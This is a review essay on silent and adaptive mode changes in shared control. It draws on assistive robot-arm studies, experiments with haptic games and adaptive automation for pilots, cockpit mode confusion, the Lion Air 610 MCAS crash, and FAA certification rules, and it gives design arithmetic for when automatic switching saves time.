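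Order had a large effect that can't be seen in the averages. People who started with the one-arrow version took 54.7 seconds per task with it, and later took 33.7 seconds with two arrows. Those who started with two arrows took 57.9 seconds, and later took 37.8 with one. Times with the fixed modes hardly depended on the order. So people took about 20 seconds longer per task with the first adaptive mapping they used, and much of that extra time disappeared within a single session. A short experiment can therefore make a changing mapping look worse than it would be for someone who used it every day.

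Several participants nevertheless found the adaptive versions unpredictable. One said, "I did not know which combination would be next when I pressed A". The system calculated a new mapping whenever the user stopped moving, but switched to it only when the user pressed A. The arrows always showed the current mapping, but participants had no way to foresee the next one.

The researchers worried that explaining why the modes came in a particular order would lead participants to trust the system over their own judgment, so neither adaptive version gave the reason for each mapping. Participants might have complained less with an explanation, but the experiment did not test a version that included one.

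Some participants also felt that they had to press the button many times to find the right movement with the adaptive versions, even though people switched fewer times with them than with the fixed modes. Users can count the presses to a fixed mode, but they have to inspect each adaptive mode as it appears, which may make a shorter search feel longer.

### The same shifts with and without cues

In the study closest to a direct test, the system changed how much the user's input counted. In *Intention Recognition for Dynamic Role Exchange in Haptic Collaboration* (Kucukyilmaz, Sezgin and Basdogan, 2012), 30 people played a computer game in which they guided a ball to four targets on a tilting board while avoiding pits. They moved the ball with a device that pushed back on the finger. Virtual springs connected the ball to both the player and the computer, and the stiffness of each spring determined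 who had more control. In the terms used here, user authority could vary between 0.1 and 0.9.

Players changed how much control the computer had by how hard they pushed. If a player's force stayed low for most of half a second, the computer gradually took over during the next three-quarters of a second. Pushing hard gave control back to the player. The thresholds for low and high force depended on each player's average force.

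Each person played under three conditions: equal control throughout, these shifts, and the same shifts with cues. The cues were two icons that grew and shrank with each side's share of control, a buzz while the computer was taking over, and a slow tremor while it was in charge.

Trust was significantly higher with the cues. Players also found the interface easier to use and the shifts easier to notice. They were in control about 37% of the time on average with or without the cues, but without the cues they tended to overestimate their control.

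The computer followed the same rules in both versions, so it was no more reliable with cues, and it is unclear whether players were right to trust it more. One reason to think they were is that players with cues had a more accurate idea of who was steering, which is necessary for trusting the computer with the right parts of the task. But the icons and vibrations also drew attention to the computer's help, and that alone could have raised trust.

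The cues made players significantly slower, perhaps because they took effort to process. But the differences in performance were no longer significant when the researchers kept the 1.6% of the data they had replaced as outliers.

The experiment also tested a mild form of unannounced change. The researchers had explained the mechanism beforehand, and each shift followed from the player's own force, so players without cues lacked a reminder but should not have been bewildered. A shift in authority also leaves the direction of a push unchanged, unlike a change that makes the same input turn the wrist instead of lifting the hand.

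Complete silence would not necessarily do more harm. In an earlier experiment by the same group, the researchers did not explain the mechanism, and some players failed to realize that their level of control was changing. People can't distrust a change they don't notice, although they may still blame the system, or themselves, for its effects.

Another change in the 2012 experiment really was silent. The software kept recalculating the force thresholds during play, and no player reported any inconsistency or trouble adapting. The researchers attribute this partly to the narrow range within which the thresholds could move. A designer probably doesn't need to announce every small adjustment like this.

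*Haptic role allocation and intention negotiation in human-robot collaboration*, a thesis on the same method, reports that people accepted the shifts only when they were "smooth and transparent". This is weak evidence for or against announcing changes, because "transparent" could mean that users didn't feel the shifts. The 2012 paper uses "transparently" in that sense, to describe threshold updates that nobody noticed.

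### Seeing the reason and agreeing to the change

One experiment varied both what pilots could see and whether they had a say. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, asked 24 US Army aviators to do four tasks at once: respond to warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on a target and manage fuel. Automation could take over a task when a pilot's estimated workload became too high.

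In half the sessions, a panel showed the pilots the estimated workload and the thresholds for switching. In the other half, they saw only the switches that controlled the automation. The researchers also varied who controlled the handover. In some sessions, a switch changed colour to suggest automating a task, and the pilot decided whether to do it. In others, the system took over or handed back tasks by itself, and the pilot could not intervene.

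Giving pilots the choice had a significant effect on the combined measure of trust (p = 0.002), but showing the system's reasoning did not (p = 0.098, above the usual threshold of 0.05). The panel also increased pilots' workload.

Having a choice affected where pilots looked more clearly than what they said. When they had a choice, they rated the system's performance only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher on average on a seven-point scale. The only individual measure that differed significantly was how much they watched the fuel task while it was automated. Depending on the display, they spent 18% or 33% of their viewing time on it when handovers were forced, and 12% or 14% when handovers were voluntary.

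Pilots with a choice received a suggestion before each handover, so they knew about it in advance, while the others had to notice that a switch had moved. The gain in trust could therefore come from the advance notice, the choice, or the ability to refuse. Pilots with a choice also scored higher on questions about the current situation, at 0.85 and 0.82 out of 1, compared with 0.70 and 0.57. One question was about which tasks had recently been automated, so the lower scores may partly reflect forced handovers that pilots missed.

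Average anticipation scores in the study by Vogl and colleagues were higher with the panel (0.72 and 0.54) than without it (0.21 and 0.36), yet the paper concludes that pilots anticipated events better without it. If those averages are right, the panel helped pilots look ahead without significantly increasing their trust. However, an example question asked pilots when the next workload prompt would appear, which is not the same as predicting what the automation will do.

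Belsare and colleagues built displays that show the goal the system has inferred. This work is related, but it doesn't establish whether a user who knows the mapping has changed trusts the arm more than one who doesn't.

### Who took part

The people in these experiments differ from the likely users of an assistive arm. No one in Herlant and colleagues' switching experiments on the arm, or in the final trials, had a disability, and none of Kronhardt and colleagues' 39 participants reported a motor impairment. The players in the 2012 game were aged 21 to 28, and the pilots were in good health. The three people who used a JACO arm daily gave interviews but did not try automatic switching.

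This could bias the results in either direction. Kronhardt and colleagues note that pressing a button takes dexterity and can cause fatigue, so avoiding five switches may be worth more to someone with limited movement. But that person may also find it harder to recover from a wrong switch. A daily user has more time to learn when the arm will switch, but also has stronger habits, which a silent change could disrupt.

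Kronhardt and colleagues cite one experiment with people closer to the intended users, in which Kim and colleagues compared manual and autonomous control of an assistive arm among people with spinal cord injuries. Once trained, participants took about as long with either. Autonomous control required significantly less effort, but participants were more satisfied with manual control.

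## Mode confusion in aircraft and the rules it led to

In the experiments on assistive arms, a wrong movement at worst wastes a few seconds or drops a block. Airline pilots have worked for decades with automation that changes mode while they use it, and when this goes badly wrong, investigators reconstruct the event second by second.

### The questions pilots ask

An airliner's flight management system can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing, using many modes. One holds a chosen rate of climb, and another follows a computed descent path. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, counted at least five ways to change altitude. Pilots select modes with buttons, but the system also changes mode by itself when it reaches a target, such as an assigned altitude, or must keep the aircraft within safe limits.

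The flight display signals most of these changes by updating a short text label, so they aren't strictly silent, but a pilot who misses the label gets no other notice of the change.

Sarter and Woods define mode awareness as the ability to track and anticipate what the automation does. Pilots who lack it are vulnerable to mode confusion, which they often discover through an automation surprise, when the aircraft does something they didn't expect or fails to do something they expected. A pilot who knows the current mode can still be surprised if they misunderstand what it does.

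The researcher Earl Wiener had earlier summed up the problem in three questions pilots commonly asked about the automation: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next? Sarter and Woods added a fourth, "how in the world did we get into that mode?" None of the four is about what the pilot's next input will do, probably because these pilots mostly supervised the automation. Someone steering an arm with a joystick also needs to know what their next input will do.

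Experience reduces these surprises but doesn't end them. Among pilots with more than a year on the Boeing 757, about 55% told Wiener that the automation still surprised them, and about 20% said it had modes and features they didn't understand. Sarter and Woods then asked 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe specific incidents. The 135 who replied gave 28 reports of "uncommanded" mode changes. Most often, the pilot had set a fixed rate of climb or descent that was too steep to keep a safe speed, and the system had switched modes to protect the speed. Only 15% of the pilots surveyed replied, and those who had experienced a surprise may have been more likely to do so, so the reports are better evidence of the kinds of surprise that occur than of how common they are.

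An input that the pilot meant for something else can also change the mode. In Sarter and Woods's account of the 1990 Airbus A320 crash at Bangalore, the pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was then within 200 feet of the previous target, the selection also activated a mode called "open descent", in which the engines went to idle and the automation ignored the programmed altitude limits. The crew discovered this 10 seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover. Like Rolland, the wheelchair that braked for obstacles its user couldn't see, the aircraft was following a fixed rule that depended on a condition the pilot had apparently not noticed.

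### Twenty pilots on a simulated flight

Sarter and Woods tested what pilots knew by putting 20 of them through a 60-minute flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in airline service, with an average of about 1,000 hours in cockpits of this kind. The other six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control. The researchers built the flight around situations that had caused trouble in their earlier studies, and asked the pilots questions during quiet periods.

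Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the standard tasks, such as changing the route or setting up an approach, but the pilots did much worse in the unusual situations.

Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. The automatic throttle drives the engines toward takeoff power until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, so if a pilot pulls the levers back before then without disconnecting it, they move forward again. Above 64 knots, the levers stay where the pilot puts them. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle. Of the four who did, one included it only because he believed it was standard procedure.

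The two most important labels during the takeoff roll show when automation takes control of the throttle and when the pilot can override it. Only five pilots expected to see both. Later, the researchers asked how to leave the automatic approach mode, which a pilot might have to do to avoid another aircraft. Seven pilots knew no method that would work.

The simulator also cut off the glideslope, a radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The only sign on the main display was that the glideslope indication and the steering bars disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display. Users are likely to miss a change when a designer signals it by removing something from the screen.

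The study is limited as evidence about silent mode changes. Every pilot had the same displays, so it can't show how much pilots would have gained from better ones. Pilots only answered a question about the aborted takeoff, and some said afterwards that they could simply have held the levers back. Sarter and Woods doubt that a pilot who didn't expect the levers to advance would do so in time. Their broader finding is that pilots can operate a system competently every day without a correct model of its modes. One participant said, "I never knew that I did not know this." This finding is well supported, because the survey, the training sessions Sarter and Woods observed and the simulator study all revealed the same difficulties.

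The aircraft in the study is now old, but aviation is still struggling with automation surprises. Barshi reaches this conclusion in the aviation safety magazine *HindSight* after following the research from Wiener's work in 1989 to a 2024 publication.

### Eleven minutes on Lion Air flight 610

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and crashed into the sea about 11 minutes later, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, reconstructed the flight from its recorders in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019).

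Boeing had given the MAX a new function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the nose seemed too high, MCAS turned the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, explains that the aim was to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. Pilots would therefore not notice MCAS when it worked as intended. Neither the flight manual nor the training mentioned it.

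MCAS relied on the measured angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had a sensor for this on each side. Mechanics had replaced the left sensor the day before, and the new one read 21 degrees too high.

The captain's control column began to shake at 6:20:35 local time, as the nose wheel left the runway. This was the first warning, and it normally means that the aircraft is close to a stall. Within 40 seconds, messages showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The captain asked for the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed.

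At 6:22:33 the flaps finished retracting, and the automatic trim pushed the nose down for about 10 seconds. The stabilizer setting fell from 6.1 to 3.8 units (a lower number means more nose-down). The captain called for the flaps to come out again and used the trim control to bring the nose back up.

Extending the flaps turned MCAS off, because the aircraft no longer met the conditions for it to run. Nobody had told the crew this. They later retracted the flaps again, and the cockpit recording contains no discussion of it. MCAS started at 6:25:27, as the flaps reached the fully retracted position.

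MCAS activated 21 times in the next five minutes or so. Each time, the crew trimmed the nose back up, usually for several seconds, and the recorded trim settings stayed between 4.5 and 6.3 units. Meanwhile the first officer read out the airspeed checklist, which he had found just before MCAS started, and answered the air traffic controllers.

At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. In KNKT's timeline, the first officer answered "I have control", and neither pilot mentioned the trimming. The last minute went as follows.

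| Time | Automatic nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim in response | Lowest stabilizer setting recorded | First officer's pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 units | Not given |
| 6:31:15 | 3 s | 1 s, then 4 s | 2.9 units | 65 lb (29 kg) |
| 6:31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 units | 82 lb (37 kg) |
| 6:31:43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 units | 93 lb (42 kg) |

Over these four rounds, the trim ran nose-down for 23 seconds and nose-up for 10. At 6:31:33 the first officer told the captain that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was talking to the controller, soon answered that it was OK. MCAS activated once more at 6:31:53, and the flight data ended a second later.

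The captain seems to have learned by practice how much trim cancelled each activation, much as the players in Aronson and Short's bubble game learned to work with their assistance. The first officer had to start without that practice, and such a skill is hard to pass on in a few words when neither pilot knows the function exists.

### What silence contributed

Without the faulty sensor, nothing on this flight would have triggered MCAS. The sensor also made MCAS harder for the crew to identify, because it set off the shaking column and the disagreement messages, which suggested an airspeed problem.

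A false reading led to a crash because MCAS could move the stabilizer so far and so often. A single activation could move it by two units or more, and another could follow as soon as the pilot had corrected the last. If MCAS had acted only once, the captain's first correction would probably have been enough, even if he didn't know what he was correcting.

Training and crew coordination also played a part. The captain had more than 5,000 hours on the 737 and the first officer more than 4,000. But examiners had noted in 2016 that the first officer had difficulty controlling the aircraft in manual flight, and in 2017 that the captain needed to improve his teamwork. The first officer began reading the airspeed checklist more than a minute after the captain asked for it. The crew never got to the handbook's checklist for a stabilizer that moves when it shouldn't, which did not require knowing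 about MCAS.

The best evidence about silent control changes comes from the night before, when a different crew, who also knew nothing about MCAS, flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. After takeoff the nose kept dropping, and an off-duty pilot in the observer's seat warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain switched off the electric stabilizer trim. When he switched it back on, the nose went down again, so he switched it off and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight to Jakarta. They needed to know only that the stabilizer was moving and how to stop it, not why it was moving. But the captain had given the controls to his first officer early on, which left him free to compare the instruments, and he had a third pilot to help.

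Missing information caused more harm after they landed. The captain wrote three warnings in the maintenance log, but left out the shaking column and that he had switched off the trim. KNKT attributes this to him not fully understanding how the effects and the failures were related. The log shows that the engineer followed the procedure for only one of these warnings, the altitude disagreement, and released the aircraft after flushing the air-pressure lines, without the leak test the procedure required. But even the complete procedures for the altitude and airspeed warnings could not have found a biased angle-of-attack sensor. The aircraft also lacked a working alert for disagreement between the two sensors, which would have led the engineer to the right test.

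So the silence took away the quickest way to diagnose the fault, first for the pilots and then for the mechanics, though it did not itself push the nose down. Its contribution to the crash can't be given as a percentage. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that KNKT listed nine contributing factors. There is also reason to doubt that disclosure alone would have made the MAX safe. A second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after another false angle-of-attack reading, even though the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had issued an emergency directive after the first accident.

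### What the rules require

Two US rules for large aircraft deal directly with this kind of problem. The broader one, 14 CFR 25.1302, dates from 2013. It is meant to reduce crew errors that stem from design and to let crews detect and manage the errors that remain, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew*.

The current text, in eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, puts the burden on the company applying for certification. Any equipment behaviour that matters to operating the aircraft must be "predictable and unambiguous" and must allow the crew to "intervene in a manner appropriate to the task". Controls and information must be clear, and the crew must be able to reach and use them as quickly as the task demands. Where safety depends on it, they must also make the crew aware of the effects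 of the crew's actions. As far as practicable, the equipment must help the crew manage errors that can reasonably be expected in service. The European rule, reproduced in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, has almost the same wording.

The rule doesn't define "predictable" or set a score that pilots must reach. It covers only "operationally-relevant" behaviour, so people could dispute whether it applies to a function like MCAS, which was meant to keep the handling familiar. The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) gives guidance on designing and evaluating equipment to meet the rule.

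The narrower rule, 25.1329, covers the autopilot, the automatic throttle and related functions, and is much more specific. Its wording dates from 2006. eCFR's *Flight guidance system* sets out these demands:

- The system must show the current mode, "including any armed modes, transitions, and reversions". An armed mode is one that is waiting for a condition before it takes over, and a reversion is an automatic return to another mode.
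- "Selector switch position is not an acceptable means of indication", since the switch may show what the pilot asked for while the system is doing something else.
- Each pilot must be able to see the indications in any lighting that the designers can expect.
- A change of mode may cause no more than a minor disturbance of the flight path, one that the crew can easily handle.
- When the autopilot disengages, each pilot must get a warning that they can both see and hear.
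- Each pilot must have a quick way to disengage the autopilot, and overriding it by force must not create a hazard.

The rule defines a disturbance as one "not consistent with response to flightcrew inputs or environmental conditions". A joystick user feels a similar mismatch after a silent change, but the rule's definition is based on the aircraft's motion rather than the pilot's expectations.

Neither rule expressly requires the system to explain why it changed mode, so 25.1329 mainly covers the first of the four questions from the cockpit and, through armed modes, part of the third. It requires an indication to be visible, but a pilot may still not notice it. It isn't clear that its list of modes would have covered MCAS, which operated while the pilot was flying by hand. A designer who applies only the mode-display rule could therefore leave out the kind of function that caused the trouble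 on the MAX.

### What carries over to a device at home

Several of these demands would suit an assistive arm with little change. The arm can show the next mode as well as the current one. Its designers can measure how far the hand moves when the mode changes and the user does nothing, and set a limit on that distance. They can also let the user stop the assistance without first working out what it is doing. Being able to do this saved the Lion Air crew on the night before the crash.

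A home user who reports that their assistive arm "sometimes goes the wrong way" is in much the same position as the captain who wrote the symptoms he understood in the maintenance log. Users can't report a change they didn't know about, so a technician needs a record of the system's modes, the goals it inferred and the changes in the user's authority.

But the rules depend on conditions that homes don't meet. Rule 25.1302 requires only that qualified crew members trained on the equipment can use it safely. Airlines test their pilots regularly, a second pilot can catch mistakes, and many failures have written procedures. A person using a robot arm to eat dinner may have had an afternoon of instruction and may be alone. Even pilots with 1,000 hours of experience misunderstood their aircraft's modes, so a designer shouldn't rely on a manual to make an arm predictable. The pilots' error rates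 don't apply to the arm, though, because an arm with four modes is far simpler than a flight management system.

Pilots also learn to look at a standard place on the display for the mode. Someone using a robotic arm to eat is watching the fork, so a similar label on a small screen beside the joystick would probably help little. Cockpit warnings have another advantage because US rules require them to reach the crew through at least two senses.

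Pilots also have more ways to intervene. They can pull against the automation or press disengagement buttons under their hands, while someone with limited strength or movement may have only the joystick. In a design like that of Liu and colleagues, letting go of the joystick gives the robot full control. But a robot arm, unlike an aircraft, can usually stop while its user works out what has happened. Stopping is safe with an empty gripper over a table, but may not be with a hot drink close to the user's face.

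## Deciding whether, when and by whom the controls are changed

The first question is whether better controls would make the change unnecessary, because the designer would then have nothing to announce. If they wouldn't, someone has to decide when each change happens and how abruptly.

### Improving the modes before automating them

Many mode switches on a robot arm come from the way its modes divide up movement. In the standard translation mode, the stick moves the hand along the axes of the arm's base. If the base stands at an angle to the table, the user has to combine inputs to follow the table's edge. The standard rotation mode is even more confusing because it turns the hand around the gripper's own axes. After the gripper has rolled by 90 degrees, the same push in the same mode turns the hand in a different direction.

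*Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) kept the two modes but changed what they do. In its translation mode, pushing the stick forward moves the hand horizontally in the direction the gripper points. Pushing it sideways swings the gripper like a wrist, and twisting it raises or lowers the hand. In its rotation mode, the axis for tilting the hand always stays horizontal. The hand's angle follows the stick's position, up to 45 degrees, and returns to its starting point if the user lets go.

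A forward push still sends the hand in different directions at different times, but the direction depends on where the gripper points, and the user is already watching the gripper. Rolland's driver, by contrast, couldn't see the obstacles that made the wheelchair brake.

Eleven people without disabilities, aged 22 to 28, used a seven-joint Kinova arm to put a banana in a bowl, pour cereal and open a cabinet. Each tried Point and Go, the standard modes, and a learned mapping that had no modes and varied with the arm's position.

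| Average per task | Standard modes | Point and Go | Learned mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 111.9 s | 76.8 s | 126.8 s |
| Mode switches | 11.1 | 7.4 | None |
| Pauses in joystick input | 52.7 | 31.2 | Not counted |

If each manual switch takes 2 seconds, which is within the range that Herlant and colleagues measured, an automatic system that made all 11.1 switches instantly and correctly would save about 22 seconds per task. Point and Go saved 35 seconds, even though users still made every switch themselves. Avoiding 3.7 switches would account for only about 7 of those seconds, so most of the gain probably came from more direct movements and less planning.

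With the learned mapping, users took 51 seconds on the banana task, compared with 63 using Point and Go, but they took 184 seconds to open the cabinet, compared with 60. Wang and colleagues suspect that two dimensions of control were too few for the harder tasks. A system without modes can therefore be slower to use than one that requires switching between them.

Point and Go helped least with pouring, where users switched modes 14.6 times, compared with 17.1 with the standard modes. Pouring depends on the direction of the box's opening rather than the gripper's. Some users also missed being able to slide the hand sideways. The researchers suggest fitting the controls to the object in the gripper, such as the spout of a jug, but the mapping would then change with the situation again.

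The participants were young, had one practice trial per system, and had no years of habit to unlearn. For someone who has used the standard modes every day, switching to Point and Go would itself be an abrupt change, but it would happen only once, and a technician could explain it beforehand. That would also be a good time to fit the mapping to the person. The editorial *NeuroDesign in human-robot interaction* (2025) describes work by Molnar and colleagues in which mappings based on users' own movements matched their mental models and made the robot's motion feel intuitive immediately.

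### Who chooses the moment and the mode

A mode switch involves two decisions, when to switch and which mode to switch to, and different people or systems can make them.

| Who chooses the moment | Who chooses the mode | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | User | The mode buttons on the JACO arm |
| User | System | A button that asks the robot to pick a mode |
| System suggests, user accepts | System suggests, user accepts | The switch that changed colour to suggest automating a pilot's task |
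| System | System | The simulated robot that changed mode when it entered a new region |

Software designers face a similar choice with menus. *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (Findlater and McGrenere, 2004) tested three versions of a menu with 27 people. Each version had a separate section at the top for four items. In one version those items never changed, in another the user chose them, and in the third the software chose items the user had selected often and recently.

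Findlater and McGrenere report that people were significantly faster with a menu that never changed than with one the software rearranged. People were also faster with a menu they arranged themselves than with the software's, but only under certain conditions. Most liked the menu they arranged themselves best. An automatic change meant to save time can therefore slow people down, perhaps because items are no longer where they remember them.

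Letting users make the changes gives them more work. Someone can set up a menu once and leave it alone, but a person using a robot arm may need a new mode every few seconds, and every button press may be tiring. In *What role can adaptive support play in an adaptable system?*, Bunt, Conati and McGrenere (2004) simulated users with a model of human cognition and found that users differ in how efficiently they customize software. They proposed that the software should help users customize it. A robot arm's software could suggest a better mode and leave the user to make the switch. The army pilots reported more trust when they had a choice of this kind, but they also received advance notice, which may explain some of the difference.

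If the system does choose, a designer may have to trade accuracy against predictability. A simple rule such as "show the last four items used" is easy to predict but will often be wrong, while a more complex rule may be right more often but hard to predict. *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008) tested the two qualities separately. Improving either made users much more satisfied. Unexpectedly, accuracy had the stronger effect on performance, on how much people used the adaptive part of the interface, and on some ratings of satisfaction.

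This is a good reason not to choose the simpler rule automatically. But accuracy and predictability have no common unit, so the comparison depends on how much Gajos and colleagues improved each one. Menu users can also read an item before they click on it, while a joystick user often discovers a wrong mode only by making a wrong movement, so predictability probably matters more on an arm than in a menu.

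### Feeling in control

Speed and accuracy don't measure users' sense of agency, the feeling that they control what happens. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* found that when the robot had more autonomy, people performed the task better but felt less agency. A designer who tunes a robotic arm only for speed will therefore tend to give it more autonomy than some users want.

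However, agency does not always require commands. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) analysed what people said about two robots that fed them. The first used motion and sound sensors in a pair of glasses to detect chewing, talking and head movements, and waited until the person seemed ready for another bite. Seventeen people tried it, two of them with motor impairments. The second monitored the person's face and head for signs of discomfort, and adjusted how fast and how close it brought the food. Twenty-six people without impairments tried it.

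Gupta and colleagues call this implicit control, because the robot acts by itself but adjusts to behaviour that the person doesn't intend as a command. In 11 of 15 relevant comments about the first robot and 13 of 15 about the second, people described feeling in control because the robot seemed to respond to them. One participant with an impairment said, "I'm in control of the meal". Nobody had told users of the second robot that it was adapting, but they noticed and many welcomed it.

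These counts come from one person's coding and exclude participants who said nothing relevant. They still show that a silent adaptation can increase the feeling of control. This result may differ from the loss of agency under shared autonomy because diners had no joystick, so the adaptation couldn't weaken or redirect an input they relied on. It only made the robot more responsive. The advantage disappeared when the first robot failed to respond. One person complained that it sometimes failed to detect that they were still chewing, so they had to keep watching it.

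Most of the people in these studies had no disability, but Goldau, Pascher and colleagues tested an adaptive mapping with 24 wheelchair users in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024). The participants were aged 19 to 68, and the test took place at a trade fair for rehabilitation and care in Düsseldorf. Twenty had limited use of their arms and hands, and three had none. Sitting in front of a shelf, they used a JACO arm to pick up a box and put it in a basket. The system suggested directions of movement, which smart glasses displayed as arrows, and the user selected one and moved the arm along it. Sixteen people used head movements to do this, and eight used a joystick.

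Everyone completed the task. Most found the system strenuous at first and easier after a little practice. But they were often unsure what the arm would do if they followed an arrow, especially when the movement curved or included a rotation. Some missed the suggestion they wanted and began to distrust the rest. Participants asked for a manual option alongside the suggestions, and for the system to show which object it was aiming at. People who already used a robot arm with a joystick had trouble applying their experience, partly because the suggested movements did not follow the usual fixed directions.

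At the end, the participants rated how much automation they would like, from 0 (complete manual control) to 10 (complete automation). Their answers peaked at 5 and were spread fairly evenly over the lower levels, and nobody chose the highest levels. The participants explained that they wanted to stay independent of technical devices, but agreed that some automation would be helpful or even essential given their physical limitations.

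The peak at 5 is weaker evidence than the absence of very high answers. People often choose the middle of a scale when they are unsure, and these participants had just used a system about halfway between manual and automatic. They also had no fixed set of modes to compare it with. The researchers had given the software the positions of the objects in advance, so it made fewer mistakes than it might at home. Even so, no single level would have satisfied everyone, so a designer should let users set the level and always give them a manual way to change mode.

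### How often an automatic switch must be right

The case for automatic switching depends partly on how quickly users notice when it goes wrong. Suppose a correct switch saves 2 seconds. A wrong one costs the time t that the user needs to notice it, plus 2 seconds to undo it. If the system is right with probability p, the average saving per switch in seconds is

saving = 2p − (1 − p) · (t + 2)

This is above zero when

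p > (t + 2) / (t + 4)

If users notice a wrong switch after 1 second, the system must be right for more than 60% of switches to save time. The threshold rises to 75% at 4 seconds and 86% at 10 seconds. These detection times (t) are assumptions, and a designer would have to measure t for the actual device. But under this formula, quick detection can make imperfect automation worthwhile. A system that is right 70% of the time loses 0.4 seconds per switch if t is 4 seconds, and gains 0.5 seconds if t is 1 second. If a beep cut t from 4 seconds to 1, the system would still save time as long as users spent less than half a second attending to each beep.

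The formula assumes that a wrong switch is one the user didn't want at all. Sometimes the user does want to switch, but to a different mode. They would have spent 2 seconds switching anyway, so the mistake delays them by only t, and the threshold falls to t / (t + 2). That is 33% when t is 1 and 67% when t is 4. A system that reliably recognizes when a switch is due can therefore be worth having even if it often picks the wrong mode.

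Accidents raise the threshold. If one wrong switch in ten causes a spill that takes a minute to clean up, spills add an average of 6 seconds to each wrong switch. With t at 1 second, the system must then be right 82% of the time instead of 60%.

A designer can reduce this risk by having the mode change only while the stick is at rest, as in Goldau and Frese's experiment. The user can then start with a small push and see how the arm moves. If the mode changes during a push, an arm moving at 10 cm a second goes 5 cm the wrong way before a user who reacts in half a second can stop it.

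The same calculation can include suggestions. Suppose that reading a suggestion takes 1 second, whether or not the user accepts it, and that accepting it replaces a 2-second manual switch. A right suggestion then saves 1 second, and a wrong one wastes 1 second. The best choice on average depends on how likely the switch is to be right.

| Chance that the switch is right | Users notice a wrong switch in 1 second | Users notice it in 4 seconds |
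|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 50 to 67% | Suggest | Suggest |
| 67 to 83% | Switch automatically | Suggest |
| Above 83% | Switch automatically | Switch automatically |

A system can use a table like this only if its confidence is accurate, so that switches it rates at 80% are right about 80% of the time. The table also compares options only by time. Someone who values agency may prefer suggestions even when automatic switching is faster, while someone who finds every button press painful may prefer automatic switching even when it is slower.

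### Changing the mapping all at once or little by little

A system has to switch modes at a single moment, but it can spread other changes over hundreds of movements. Suppose, for illustration, that it has to rotate a mapping by 60 degrees and that the user corrects 20% of the remaining error after each movement. If the system makes the whole rotation at once, the first movement misses the target by the full length of the movement, and the user needs 12 corrections to bring the error below 5 degrees. If it rotates the mapping by half a degree per movement, the user's error levels off at 2.5 degrees, or about 4 mm on a 10 cm movement.

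In this simple model, the errors over all movements add up to 300 degrees in both cases, but gradual change divides them into misses too small to knock over a glass. An error of 2.5 degrees is also smaller than the shifts people in the reaching experiment could detect, so users who noticed anything would probably blame their own aim.

The system can usefully announce an abrupt change, an advantage that the arithmetic leaves out. A user who knows that pushing the stick forward now means left may adapt in a movement or two, but hardly anyone could use an announcement that the mapping has turned by half a degree.

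In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) had twelve people use a mouse to steer a cursor to a target while software abruptly rotated the direction of their input. The software tried up to 30 angles per person, for 10 attempts each, and favoured angles at which the person's commands were less erratic and had a clearer effect. At first, people often headed away from the target, oscillated around it, or got stuck at the edge of the screen. After 150 attempts, they tended to move in straight lines.

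The software usually settled on a rotation close to 0 or 180 degrees. A 180-degree rotation causes the largest possible error for someone still relying on the old mapping, because the cursor moves in exactly the wrong direction. But "do the opposite" is an easy rule to learn, so the size of the first error is a poor guide to how hard a new mapping will be once the user knows about it.

### The case for gradual change without notice

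Sometimes a system must keep changing for its controls to stay the same from the user's point of view, which is a strong argument for silent, gradual change. In *X2T* (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2022), 12 people typed by looking at one of eight words on a screen while a webcam filmed their eyes. Standard software was calibrated once at the start, and its mapping then stayed fixed. During the session it became less accurate, so that the same intention began to produce different words, probably because people moved their heads and the light changed.

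An alternative system treated every backspace as a sign that it had chosen the wrong word, and updated itself after each selection. It kept its initial accuracy while the standard version got worse, and it did better for 10 of the 12 people. Users also felt that it improved more over time.

Users also adapted to the learning version, without any instruction to do so. When the researchers replayed glances recorded with the standard version, the learning version was less accurate than it had been on glances made with it. The standard version also did worse than the learning version on glances made with the learning version, so users had not simply started giving clearer input.

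Each update helped preserve the one rule users needed, which was that looking at a word selects it. Announcing about 250 updates per person would have interrupted users' typing to report changes in a neural network that they could neither understand nor act on, so it is better to make updates like these silently.

The argument is weaker for a robot arm, because few inputs are as clear as a backspace. In 98.6% of their interactions, users of the typing system deleted a wrong word or left a correct one alone. A sudden push on a joystick, however, might mean that the arm made a mistake, the user changed their mind, or they are testing the controls.

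Small changes also add up. When Gao and colleagues trained the same method on one person's handwriting, it recognized 99.5% of that person's characters but only 1.7 to 3.3% of those written by three other people. If software that has adapted this far to its user returns to factory settings after a repair, months of small changes are lost at once. The system should therefore save the user's mapping, restore it on a new device, and warn the user before any reset.

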